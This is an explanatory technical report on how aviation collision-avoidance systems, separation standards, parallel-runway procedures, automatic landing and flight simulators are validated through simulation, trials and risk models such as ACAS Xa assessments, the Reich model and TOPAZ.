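EUROCONTROL recommended that Europe accept ACAS Xa and monitor it closely from its first day in service. One reason for the monitoring was possible gaps in the encounter model. Another was that the part of the system that tracks other aircraft had been tested on tens of thousands of flight hours of data, compared with the equivalent of billions for the part that chooses resolution advisories. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment had involved tracking and had taken more than a year to find and correct.

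The FAA had already issued a technical standard order for ACAS Xa in February 2020. Such an order sets the minimum standard equipment must meet for approval, but does not require airlines to install it.

In *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed letting airlines choose between ACAS Xa and TCAS in European airspace. It sent its final proposal to the European Commission under the same title in 2024. One respondent to the consultation wanted ACAS Xa to be compulsory on new aircraft, but EASA replied that the benefits were not well enough proven to justify this. It expected the main gain to be smoother operations, with some increase in safety, and planned to monitor the system's introduction. EASA's draft regulation describes ACAS Xa only as "equivalent" to TCAS for European airspace, a more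 modest claim than a 16 to 24 per cent improvement. Evidence that the system is no worse than TCAS is enough to permit its use, but a mandate would also have to justify the cost.

### Logic optimised against a model

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote. It estimates the time to the closest approach and issues an RA when that time falls below a threshold and the predicted miss distances are small. The threshold ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. The developers of ACAS X instead had a computer calculate the best action for each of a very large number of situations and store the results in tables.

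The calculation needs a model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and a reward function, which assigns a penalty to each undesirable event. It uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the closest approach:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here, s is the current situation, including the relative altitude, vertical rates and time left, and a is a possible action, which can be to give no alert. R is the immediate reward, usually a penalty. P is the model's probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the value of the best action available in s′. In flight, the sensors leave some doubt about the true situation, so the software weights the stored values by each situation's probability.

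Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NMAC carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an RA a penalty of 10. If the chance of an NMAC is 3 per cent without an RA and 0.5 per cent with one, the average penalty is 30 points without the RA and 10 + 5 = 15 with it, so the table's entry is to alert. If the chances are 1 per cent and 0.2 per cent, the average penalties are 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, so the entry is to wait.

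Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance that a pilot will make a late turn, when the real chance is 3 per cent. The system will then stay silent when it should alert. A test that draws its encounters from the same model will also produce NMACs in 1 per cent of these cases, so waiting will appear to be right. Because the optimisation and the test share the same error, only a test with a different model or different data can reveal it.

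The developers also adjusted the system by hand. According to Stroeve, they simulated each version on sets of encounters, judged the results, changed the reward function and optimised again. Early versions penalised only near-collisions and a few kinds of resolution advisory, and later ones needed many more penalties to behave acceptably. Any encounter set used in this process therefore influenced the design, so good results on that set are partly due to tuning.

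EUROCONTROL's validation was partly independent. The FAA led the development of ACAS Xa, and the European test used traffic records from other countries and a separate simulator. The FAA had also tested the system on deliberately difficult encounters that were not meant to resemble normal traffic. But CREME adapts a method from Lincoln Laboratory, which also developed the optimisation behind ACAS X. The European study also used the customary assumptions about pilots and altimeters, and new radar data cannot reveal errors in those assumptions.

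### Simplified pilots and sensors

Stroeve tested these two assumptions in CAVEAT. Conventional studies simulate each encounter once, with exact altimeters, and account for altimeter error afterwards. At 12,000 feet, the combined error of two altimeters has a standard deviation of about 76 feet. If a simulated encounter ends with the aircraft 200 feet apart, there is about a one in ten chance that the true separation was under 100 feet, so the analyst counts a tenth of an NMAC. EUROCONTROL applied its altimeter errors this way.

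The method treats the error as a small shift in the final separation, but the error also affects which resolution advisory (RA) the system issues. In one TCAS encounter where one pilot did not respond, one set of sensor errors led TCAS to tell the other aircraft to climb, which resulted in a separation of 1,380 feet. With another set, TCAS told it to descend, and the separation was 53 feet. Correcting the final altitude cannot account for this difference.

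Stroeve generated eight sets of 50,000 encounters and ran each encounter 20 times with new random errors. In the sets that included turns or changes of vertical rate, the conventional method underestimated the NMAC probability by 5 to 8 per cent for TCAS and by 9 to 39 per cent for ACAS Xa. The underestimate may have been larger for ACAS Xa because developers tuned it on results that already contained this error.

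Repeating every encounter 20 times would have increased EUROCONTROL's computing time from three months to about five years. Running each encounter once, with one random draw of errors, takes less computing time and removes the same bias, but the sampling error is somewhat larger.

The pilot assumptions turned out to matter more. The standard pilot always complies, with the same timing. To represent others, analysts simulate a second case in which one of the two pilots never responds, and combine the results:

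P = R · P(both respond) + (1 − R) · P(one responds)

where R is the probability of a response. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. EUROCONTROL's figures can show how much that matters. Take a risk ratio of 0.2 per cent when both pilots respond, and 3.9 per cent for TCAS or 2.1 for ACAS Xa when one does not. With R at 0.9, the formula gives 0.57 and 0.39 per cent, so ACAS Xa looks about a third better. Now suppose that each pilot independently fails to respond one time in ten. Both respond in 81 per cent of encounters, one in 18 per cent and neither in 1 per cent. That last group gets no protection from either system and adds a full percentage point to both ratios, which become 1.86 and 1.54 per cent. The advantage of ACAS Xa shrinks to about a sixth.

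It is realistic to assume that pilots ignore or move against one in ten resolution advisories (RAs). Stroeve cites a European sample of 1,176 RAs in which, after 8 seconds, pilots had not followed the first RA or had moved the wrong way in 10 per cent of cases. In another 31 per cent, they had responded too weakly. Around 20 large US airports, pilots followed only 62 per cent of climb and descend RAs.

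In Stroeve's results for the most complicated encounters, which involve both turns and changes of vertical rate, the ranking of the two systems depends on these assumptions. All of these encounters would end in near mid-air collisions (NMACs) without a collision avoidance system.

| Assumptions | NMACs left per 10,000, TCAS | NMACs left per 10,000, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sensors, standard pilots | 31 | 20 |
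| Sensor errors, standard pilots | 39 | 34 |
| Sensor errors, pilots always respond but vary in timing and strength | 46 | 49 |
| As above, but each pilot ignores the first RA one time in ten and may follow a later one | 76 | 95 |
| As above, but pilots who ignore the first RA ignore them all | 195 | 211 |
| Sensor errors, one standard pilot, one who never responds | 333 | 398 |

ACAS Xa's initial advantage over TCAS of more than a third disappears as the assumptions become more realistic. This does not overturn EUROCONTROL's result. Stroeve used a development version of ACAS Xa without ADS-B, sampled speeds and turns uniformly from a range instead of from traffic records, and placed every encounter at 12,000 feet, within the altitude band where EUROCONTROL had also found TCAS better. In straight flight, which is much more common, there were fewer than half as many NMACs with ACAS Xa as with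 TCAS when one pilot never responded. Stroeve draws no final conclusion about which system is safer and recommends a wider study of the latest version of ACAS Xa.

EUROCONTROL had explained in the 2022 report that it took a simpler approach because there were too many combinations of settings to test. It examined ideal cases carefully and then checked how well the system coped with degraded ones. EUROCONTROL's study used only the standard pilot and the one who never responds, although a more realistic pilot model was available. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) mentions a "typical" pilot model that reflects the range of responses seen in real flights.

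Stroeve finds that pilots' failure to respond has a far larger effect than the difference between the systems, and EUROCONTROL agrees that better compliance is a more important source of safety than better logic. Its own estimates suggest the same. It expects about one mid-air collision in Europe every 10 years with TCAS and one every 3 years without it, so TCAS leaves about 30 per cent of the risk, compared with 4.9 per cent in simulations where pilots follow every RA perfectly. Some Airbus aircraft can now follow RAs automatically, which would bring real responses closer to the simulated ones.

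### Fixed thresholds for drones

A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so its operator may need a detect-and-avoid system. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger unmanned aircraft, keeps the drone "well clear" of other traffic and avoids collisions if that fails, according to the description of its standard on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards.

The successor to TCAS should do at least as well as TCAS in these tests. Small drones have no established system to serve as a benchmark, so ASTM International's standard F3442 sets fixed limits. The risk ratio for NMACs may be at most 0.18 if the other aircraft transmits its position and 0.30 if it does not. The risk ratio for loss of well-clear distance (2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically) may be at most 0.40 and 0.50 in the same two cases.

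These limits are more fairly compared with the roughly 12 per cent of risk that remains with TCAS when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system. The lower TCAS figure of 4.9 per cent includes many encounters in which both aircraft manoeuvre.

The sampling error is manageable. If a drone's measured risk ratio is 0.16, about 900 NMACs without the system are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true ratio on that set of encounters is below 0.18. The mix of encounters can affect the result much more. An unusually easy set makes a system look safer than it is. Part of this error cancels when two systems are compared on the same set, but none of it cancels when a drone is tested against a fixed limit, so the drone's result can be no more reliable than the encounter model behind it.

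## Fast-time and human-in-the-loop simulation in air traffic management

Air traffic controllers apply separation rules, such as keeping two airliners 1,000 feet apart vertically, and this normally keeps aircraft far enough apart that no collision avoidance system has to act. An authority that wants to reduce a separation to fit in more traffic first sets a target level of safety, which is the highest accident rate it will accept for the operation. It then compares the expected collision risk with that target.

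### The Reich model and vertical separation

In 1976, aircraft above 29,000 feet still had to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically. The National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, studied the altimeter and piloting errors that prevented a smaller separation. Most of the world has since reduced this distance to 1,000 feet, a change known as the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM). AAMA's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026), a presentation by Australia's airspace monitoring agency, gives the international targets: at most 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from technical causes, such as altimeter errors, and at most 5 from all causes.

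Analysts estimate the technical risk with the Reich model, which the British researcher P. G. Reich published in the 1960s for ocean routes. It treats each aircraft as a box and counts a collision when two boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. One form of it is:

N = E × (L/d) × P(side) × P(height) × (u/2L + v/2W + w/2H)

N is an aircraft's collision rate per flight hour. L, W and H are the aircraft's length, width and height, and u, v and w are the relative speeds of the two aircraft in those three directions. E, called occupancy, is the average number of aircraft on the neighbouring path within a distance d ahead or behind. Multiplying E by L/d gives the chance that one of them is alongside. P(side) and P(height) are the chances of overlap in the other two directions.

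The factors before the bracket give the share of flying time in which an aircraft overlaps another in all three directions. The bracket converts this share into a number of collisions. A lengthwise overlap lasts 2L/u hours, because one aircraft has to move 2L relative to the other to get past. If the overlaps are shorter, the same share of time contains more of them.

In an example with mostly invented numbers, each aircraft is 0.03 nautical miles long and wide and 0.008 high, and two others fly on the next level within 120 nautical miles, so E × L/d is 0.0005. P(side) is 0.1, and P(height) is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the limit in the international specification. If the aircraft overtake each other at 24 knots and drift at 3 knots sideways and 0.8 vertically, the bracket is 400 + 50 + 50 = 500, and the result is about 0.4 collisions per billion flight hours, well within the target. If the neighbouring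 traffic is equally dense but oncoming, at a closing speed of 960 knots, the bracket rises to 16,100 and the result to nearly 14, more than five times the target.

P(height) is the hardest input to estimate because errors of 1,000 feet are too rare to measure directly. Moek and Smeltink (2005), in *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM*, estimated it for Africa and the Indian Ocean. They fitted error curves to European measurements of each aircraft type, weighted the curves by each type's share of African flying, and used the far tail of the combined curve to estimate P(height). The estimated proportion of errors above 500 feet was 12.8 per million, compared with a permitted 3.5. The estimated proportion of errors close to 1,000 feet, which matter most for a collision, was half the permitted level. The technical risk met its target, but the total risk did not, and Moek and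 Smeltink thought crews and controllers had probably reported too few incidents.

### Errors that no altimeter explains

The total includes aircraft that were at the wrong level because somebody made a mistake. In an AAMA training example, one control centre tells the next to expect an aircraft at 31,000 feet, but it arrives at 33,000. For each report of such an error, a group of specialists works out how many minutes the aircraft spent at a level where nobody was protecting it and how many levels it crossed. Analysts then use the collision model to convert these figures into risk.

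| Airspace and year | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total (target: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2024 | 0.32 | 4.58 | 4.91 |
| Indonesia, 2025 | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |

The figures, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours, come from JASMA (2025), which monitors Japanese airspace, and from AAMA's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Jakarta and Ujung Pandang Flight Information Regions* (2026). Mistakes account for more than nine tenths of the risk in both. Japan's total was more than double the previous reported figure and so close to the target that a few unreported incidents could put the true value above it. Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, issued a separate warning about one kind of mistake, coordination errors between control units, in *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025).

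Analysts can put past mistakes into the formula, but they cannot use it to predict the mistakes people will make under a new procedure. It also does not represent a controller who notices that two aircraft are converging and turns one away. In *Safety Risk Assessment by Monte Carlo Simulation of Complex Safety Critical Operations*, Blom, Stroeve and de Jong regard this omission as the formula's most severe shortcoming. It matters little over an ocean without radar, but safety near a busy airport depends on controllers intervening, so analysts there need a simulation that includes them.

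### Approaches to parallel runways

An airport with parallel runways can land more aircraft in cloud if arrivals on the two runways do not have to be staggered. Morrow-Magyarits and Ozmore (1999), in *Terminal Air Traffic Control Radar and Display System Recommendations*, put the gain at up to 40 per cent. The danger is a "blunder", in which an aircraft on one approach turns towards the other. A controller then has to order the threatened aircraft out of the way.

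At 150 knots, an aircraft heading 30 degrees off course moves sideways at about 127 feet per second. It crosses a gap of 4,300 feet in 34 seconds and one of 3,000 feet in 24, which leaves little time to respond. An ordinary airport radar updates every 4.8 seconds, during which the aircraft moves about 600 feet sideways. A radar that updates every second reduces this to 127 feet, so the FAA hoped faster radar would allow runways to be closer together.

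From 1988 onwards, the FAA ran more than 20 human-in-the-loop simulations to find out how close together parallel runways could be for simultaneous instrument approaches. *Simultaneous Independent and Dependent Parallel Instrument Approaches* (Massimini, 2006) describes the procedure. Working controllers sat at radar displays and handled simulated traffic for about an hour at a time. Staff at keyboards steered most of the aircraft, but airline pilots flew some in certified flight simulators connected by telephone line. Five or six times an hour, the test director made an aircraft turn by up to 30 degrees, timed so that it would hit one of the aircraft flown by the airline pilots if nobody acted. In the worst cases, the turning aircraft also ignored instructions to turn back. The test failed if the two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other.

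Each set-up produced about 200 blunders. The analysts then ran a fast-time Monte Carlo simulation of more than 100,000 blunders, randomly combining the measured reaction times of controllers and pilots with different aircraft speeds and positions. This gave a precise estimate of how often a worst-case blunder toward another aircraft would end in failure.

To compare that estimate with the target, the analysts multiplied it by the chance that such a blunder would happen at all:

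P(accident) = P(failure) × 1/17 × 1/100 × 1/2,000 × 2

The 1/2,000 is the assumed chance of a blunder on any approach, and 1/100 is the assumed share of blunders that are worst cases. The 1/17 is the chance that, given the usual spacing, the blundering aircraft is on course to hit another rather than pass through a gap. The final factor of 2 is included because a collision counts as two accidents. The target was one fatal accident in 25 million approaches, which the FAA derived from the accident record of North American airlines. To meet this target, P(failure) must be at most 6.8 per cent.

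| Runway spacing | Equipment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 feet | Ordinary radar, monochrome display | Rejected, 1990 |
| 4,300 feet | Ordinary radar, colour display with alerts | Approved, 1991 |
| 3,400 feet | 2.4-second radar, colour display with alerts | Approved, 1990 |
| 3,000 feet | 1-second radar, colour display with alerts | Rejected, 1991 |
| 3,000 feet, one approach angled by 1 degree | Same | Rejected, June 1994 |
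| 3,000 feet, one approach angled by 2.5 degrees | Same | No decision, July 1994; approved, October 1995 |

The straight 3,000-foot approach failed because aircraft strayed so close to the middle that controllers broke off too many approaches unnecessarily, which cancelled the capacity gain. The version angled by 1 degree solved that problem but missed the safety target.

The first row conflicts with a rule already in force. The FAA had allowed independent approaches at 4,300 feet since 1974, citing data and experience from Atlanta, where the runways were 4,400 feet apart. MITRE's model did not then support the figure. Massimini, who worked at MITRE, records that MITRE recalibrated the model to match 4,300 feet after the FAA had declared that spacing safe. In 2006, the rule still allowed independent approaches to two runways at that spacing with ordinary radar and displays, despite the failed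 simulation of 1990. The rule had a long record of successful operation in its favour, but that record is hard to weigh because nobody knows how many blunders it contains.

### Numbers that the trials did not supply

A sample of 200 blunders can be enough to support a target of one accident in 25 million approaches, because most of the rarity in the equation comes from the assumed factors. The trials need only show that controllers and pilots fail less than 6.8 per cent of the time. If all 200 blunders were worst cases on a collision course, seven or fewer failures would show this with 95 per cent confidence.

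But the FAA had no data on how often blunders occur or how often the pilot fails to respond. In 1995 it ordered its staff to collect some, but it received none and cancelled the order. Controllers at Chicago O'Hare recalled that "something" happened once or twice a year, in about 20,000 such approaches. Analysts derived the figure of one in 2,000 by calculating the highest blunder rate at which the tested procedure would still meet the target, and everyone involved agreed that the real rate must be lower. If the controllers' memories are right, the margin is a factor of five to ten. That margin disappears if one blunder in ten, rather than one in 100, is a worst case.

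The FAA, airlines and unions also set the 30-degree angle by agreement. Some controllers said they had seen 90-degree turns. The 500-foot criterion is conservative, since many aircraft that pass within 500 feet of each other do not collide.

The reaction times are real measurements, but of people in an unusual situation. In one hour, the controllers dealt with as many blunders as the O'Hare controllers recalled from roughly three to six years. To preserve surprise, the organisers didn't tell controllers the test criteria, and a blunder at first looked like ordinary wandering. Even so, a controller who has just seen three blunders is much more likely to be watching for another than a controller at the end of a quiet shift. Five seconds of extra delay would use up a fifth of a 3,000-foot gap.

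Preparation affected the trial results. In July 1994, the 3,000-foot procedure with the 2.5-degree angle narrowly failed to meet the safety limit. The FAA's working group blamed poor training, gave controllers eight hours of practice with the equipment, including rehearsed blunders, and taught pilots to fly the escape manoeuvre by hand. When the group repeated the test in 1995, there were no failures. It made similar training a condition of approval. That is a fair use of the result, but the trial measured people soon after their practice, and a controller at a real airport might go years before needing the skill.

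Rare mistakes may also be missing from the recorded reactions. If a controller addresses the wrong aircraft in one blunder out of 1,000, there is an 18 per cent chance of seeing that mistake in 200 blunders. The 100,000 simulated blunders do not raise that chance, because they draw on the same recorded reactions.

### Modelling people as agents

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR addresses rare mistakes by modelling how they arise. In its TOPAZ method, pilots and controllers first list everything that might go wrong, and nobody may analyse or solve the problems at this stage. Analysts then group the hazards into scenarios, ask experts to estimate the risk of each, and simulate only those the experts cannot judge well enough.

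Blom and colleagues applied TOPAZ to a runway that taxiing aircraft sometimes cross. Three of the nine scenarios needed simulation. In one of these, an aircraft crosses while another is taking off. For this scenario they identified ten types of agent, of which seven are human roles, such as the pilot flying and the runway controller, and three are technical systems. Each human agent has its own understanding of the situation, which can be wrong. A pilot may believe the aircraft is on an ordinary taxiway when it is about to enter the runway, or a controller may not know that maintenance staff have switched off an alarm. The human agents look, talk and react second by second, and a collision can result even if each acts sensibly on what it believes.

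For a crossing 1,000 metres from the start of the runway, about 83 per cent of the collision risk came from pilots who thought they were on an ordinary taxiway. Cases in which an alert or radio system had failed contributed less than a thousandth, so an analysis limited to equipment failures would have missed almost all the risk. In the model, pilots, controllers and alerts together prevented 99.8 per cent of the collisions that the mistaken pilots would otherwise have caused, but the controller added very little to what the two pilots achieved by looking out.

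These results depend on how the modellers represent human attention, and nobody can check the collision rate against real collisions. The developers of TOPAZ therefore list every known difference between the model and reality and estimate its effect on the risk. Everdij, Blom and Stroeve (2006), in *Structured assessment of bias and uncertainty in Monte Carlo simulated accident risk*, apply this method to a hypothetical air route with two opposing streams of traffic at the same level. They found 162 assumptions, 89 of them numerical values and 73 of other kinds, such as omitted hazards.

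The analysts estimate the likely error in each numerical value and rerun the simulation to see how strongly the risk depends on that value. For the other assumptions, experts estimate the probability p that the assumption is false and the factor q by which the risk would change if it were. The modelled risk is then multiplied by 1 + p(q − 1). For instance, the model left out the automatic alert that warns controllers of a conflict. The experts judged that an alert would typically be present (p of about 0.8) and would multiply the risk by about 0.44 (q). The correction is therefore 1 + 0.8 × (0.44 − 1), or about 0.55, which means that this omission alone had nearly doubled the modelled risk.

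According to the uncorrected model, the two streams had to be 25 kilometres apart to meet the target. After the corrections, Everdij and colleagues expected the real risk at that distance to be 3.5 times lower, and concluded that the streams could be about 4 kilometres closer. But their 95 per cent interval ran from 12.2 times lower than the expected risk to 4.5 times higher. The upper end is about 1.3 times the target at 25 kilometres and about 4.5 times at 21 kilometres. A cautious authority would therefore not allow the closer spacing on this evidence. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the method treats the experts' corrections for the 73 other assumptions as exact and does not correct for hazards that nobody thought of.

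Publishing the interval is still more useful than publishing a single figure, because it shows readers which assumptions to investigate next. Blom and colleagues did not take this step for the runway crossing, so their percentages apply only to the model and not yet to an airport. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) have since used this kind of agent-based simulation for drones and air taxis.

### Reaching rare events faster

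Simulating collisions directly takes a very long time. Suppose a near-collision requires three successive failures, each with a chance of one in 1,000. A direct simulation would produce one near-collision in a billion runs on average. Analysts can instead run the first stage 100,000 times, save the 100 or so situations that end in failure, start 100,000 runs of the second stage from those, and repeat the process for the third. They then multiply the three failure proportions to estimate the probability of a near-collision, using 300,000 runs in total. TOPAZ uses the same principle.

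In *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, Thipphavong tested a version of this at NASA on a proposed system in which ground computers would keep aircraft apart. Two ground programs would each have a chance to prevent a collision, followed by TCAS and finally by the pilots looking out for other aircraft. Thipphavong identified five combinations of failures that could lead to a collision and estimated their likelihood with nine small simulations.

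| | Direct simulation, 10 billion runs | Accelerated method |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 15.7 hours | 63 minutes |
| Chance of a near mid-air collision | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Chance of a collision | 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The estimates differ by 11 and 9 per cent, which could easily be chance. The direct simulation produced only 89 collisions, so its sampling error for collisions is about 11 per cent. The comparison shows that the shortcut gives the same answer as the full model, but it does not test how well the model matches reality. The model assumes, for example, that the crew always correctly carries out any safe manoeuvre the system finds and sends to the aircraft.

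The main benefit is that analysts can rerun the simulation with different assumptions. When Thipphavong made transponder failures 100 times more likely, the average time between near-collisions fell from 87 years to 3. Similar changes to the cockpit loudspeaker's failure rate had little effect. An authority would then know which failure rate most needs measuring.

### What European validation accepts from each kind

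European researchers follow a common procedure, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). EUROCONTROL and its research partners developed it in 2004, according to *What is E-OCVM* (2007). *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)* (Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco, 2006) describes it as the standard for all European air traffic management research. SESAR adopted it. A concept moves from a first definition to a feasibility study and then to preparation for industrial development, and needs stronger evidence at each stage.

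Fast-time simulation is most useful for assessing feasibility. It can show how capacity, delay or collision risk would change if people behaved as the model assumes, and which factors matter most. In *Analysis of safety performances for parallel approach operations with performance based navigation*, Förster, Fricke and colleagues (2019) simulated 180 million blunders for a sensitivity analysis, far more than controllers could work through. Human-in-the-loop trials are most useful later, to show whether controllers and pilots can carry out the procedure, how quickly they react and whether the workload is bearable. Neither method can establish how often people will make a rare mistake in service, so authorities keep collecting incident reports after approval, as they do for vertical separation.

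A favourable feasibility result may settle little, as a recent SESAR project shows. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) examined whether aircraft could fly 500 feet apart vertically if they measured height by satellite navigation instead of air pressure, which would double the capacity of the airspace. They found that the technical risk could theoretically meet the target by a small margin, but that problems with collision avoidance systems and with the jamming and faking of satellite signals would have to be solved first. Technical risk is also the smaller part of the total. With levels 500 feet apart, an aircraft that strays by 1,000 feet would reach the second occupied level instead of the first, so the mistakes that already dominate the risk in Japan and Indonesia could become more dangerous.

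## Simulation in the certification of automatic landing, avionics and flight simulators

An automatic landing depends mainly on aerodynamics, wind, the guidance signal and the landing gear, all of which engineers can measure and describe with equations. Authorities therefore accept simulation as evidence for probabilities as low as one in ten million, once flight tests have shown that the equations match the aircraft. In simulations of air traffic, by contrast, the least reliable inputs are those that describe people.

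### Thousands of simulated landings

An automatic landing system follows a guidance signal towards the runway, raises the nose just before touchdown and sets the aircraft down. Airlines use it in fog, when the crew might see the runway too late to correct a mistake. The European rule, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), requires the manufacturer to show how rarely the aircraft would land outside the safe part of the runway.

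For each simulated landing, a computer draws random values for the aircraft's weight and balance, the wind and turbulence, the errors in the guidance signal and the small differences between sets of equipment. It then calculates the aircraft's motion step by step until the wheels touch down, and records the position, sink rate and bank angle. The manufacturer compares the distribution of results from thousands of landings with EASA's limits.

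| Event | Highest probability when all variables vary as expected | Highest probability with one variable at its worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 metres past the start of the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 823 metres) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 metres) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centre line | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
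| Load on the structure above its design limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The worst-value test reveals dangers that are too rare to raise the average much. Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place with the aircraft's balance at the edge of the permitted range, and one in 5,000 of those ends too far along the runway. These landings add only 0.2 per million to the average probability of this outcome. With the balance held at that edge, however, the probability is 1 in 5,000, twenty times the limit.

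The US counterpart, the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), sets the same average limits. It replaced circulars from 1999 and 2002 in May 2026. Manufacturers may not take credit for how seldom pilots would use the system, so an unacceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 remains unacceptable even if only one landing in ten is automatic. Both authorities also publish wind models for these simulations. A manufacturer that wants to simulate milder winds has to persuade the authority to accept a different model.

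The number of simulated landings needed depends on what the analyst assumes about the shape of the distribution of touchdown points. If it is normal, a touchdown has a one-in-a-million chance of falling more than 4.75 standard deviations from the mean in a given direction. If the mean is midway between the limits of 60 and 823 metres, each limit is 381.5 metres away, so the standard deviation may be at most 80 metres. Five thousand landings are enough to measure the standard deviation with a standard error of about 1 per cent.

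But the tails may not follow the normal curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 78 metres in 99 landings out of 100 and, because of gusts, twice that in the remaining one. The overall standard deviation is then 79 metres, and a normal curve with that value puts 0.7 landings per million beyond 823 metres. The true figure is over 70 per million. The analyst can avoid this error by running more landings instead of fitting a curve. By the rule of three, three million simulated landings with none beyond the limit support the claim without any assumption about the distribution's shape, though only for the aircraft and weather in the model.

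### What the flight tests check

Manufacturers typically fly about 100 test landings to check the model. Instruments record the wind and the aircraft's path, controls, speed and sink rate, and engineers compare these recordings with simulated landings in matching conditions. Even if all the test landings are good, they show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, which is 30,000 times the limit.

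The test flights are supposed to reach the strongest steady wind used in the simulation. Because that wind may not occur during testing, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80 per cent of it, which is at least 20 knots for a headwind limit of 25 knots. The manufacturer then has to show that the simulation matches those landings, that the aircraft's weight and balance were close to the least favourable combination, and that the system still has some margin when the simulated wind reaches the limit.

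For airports at high elevations, the two authorities set limits in feet on how far simulation can extend test results. Thin air makes an aircraft land faster, by about 13 per cent at 8,000 feet compared with sea level. A manufacturer that has made 10 to 15 good landings at 5,000 feet can use simulation to gain approval up to 8,000 feet. Landings at 9,000 feet allow an extension to only 10,000 feet, and from 11,000 feet upwards the authorities give no credit for simulation. If a cold day makes the air at a 5,000-foot airport as dense as it normally is at 3,000 feet, the tests count as landings at 3,000 feet and support approval only up to 7,000 feet.

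Some systems leave the landing to a pilot, who follows guidance on a transparent display in front of the windscreen. The simulation then includes people again, and the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones, flown by pilots with different levels of experience. These pilots should not have had special recent practice in handling display failures, and the failures should come without warning. These conditions are stricter than those of the FAA's 1995 parallel-runway trials, in which controllers rehearsed the emergency for hours beforehand.

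### Simulators that train pilots

Pilots can meet some training, testing and experience requirements in a simulator, so regulators have to know that the simulator behaves like the aircraft. The US rules for qualifying simulators are in Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations, *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006). EASA has similar standards.

The company responsible for the simulator compiles a test guide. For each test, the guide shows a recording from a real flight alongside the simulator's output under the same conditions and states how far the two may differ. In a normal landing, for example, the simulated airspeed must stay within 3 knots of the recording and the pitch angle within 1.5 degrees. Pilots who know the aircraft also fly the simulator and judge whether it handles correctly.

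To keep a simulator's approval, the company must run all the measured tests every year, spread over at least four inspections. FAA staff normally visit every 12 months for about four hours, rerun 8 to 15 of the tests and spend most of the remaining time flying the simulator. If the company moves the simulator to another location, the simulator automatically loses its approval until the FAA clears it again. The company has 10 days to report any new data about the real aircraft that might affect the simulator, and 45 days to say when it will use the data or why it will not.

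These comparisons reveal only the differences that somebody tests for. Boeing had to correct simulators for the 737 MAX in 2019 because a control wheel took less force to turn by hand in the simulators than in the aircraft.

### Beyond the stall warning

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. For decades, simulator makers had little flight data from beyond the point where the stall warning sounds, because pilots trained to recover at the warning and flying an airliner into a full stall is dangerous. A stalled aircraft may also roll left on one attempt and right on the next, so a single recording is a poor standard for checking a simulator. Simulators still produced some motion beyond the warning, but it was often gentler than the real aircraft's, so a pilot could learn a recovery that worked only in the simulator.

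In 2009, a Colgan Air captain responded to a stall warning near Buffalo by pulling the nose up, and 50 people died in the crash. Congress then required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and in upsets, which are unintended extreme attitudes. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2014) proposed simulator standards for both, and for icing, gusting crosswinds and bounced landings. The FAA adopted new standards in 2016.

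Engineers base the newer stall models on flight-test data where they have it, and otherwise on wind-tunnel measurements and calculations. A pilot who knows how the aircraft stalls then judges the model, but this judgment is weaker evidence than a match with recorded data. To compensate, the simulator shows the instructor how well supported the model is at each moment, using a chart of the aircraft's angles to the airflow. The chart marks where flight tests have validated the model, where it is based on wind-tunnel data or calculations, and where it extrapolates. Upset exercises, which may pitch the nose up more than 25 degrees or bank the aircraft more than 45 degrees, must stay within the range for which the simulator is valid.

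### Certification by analysis

A simulator that is good enough for training may still be unsuitable for certifying an aircraft. The FAA warns, for example, that such a simulator may represent the last few feet above the runway too crudely. SAE's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft, Products* (2025), intended mainly for air taxis and similar new aircraft, requires separate evidence before a manufacturer uses a training simulator for certification.

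In certification by analysis, calculation replaces some of the physical tests an aircraft would otherwise need. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on aircraft structures, explains when this is possible by comparing two sets of conditions. The validation domain covers the conditions in which engineers have checked the model against measurements, and the application domain covers those in which they want to rely on it.

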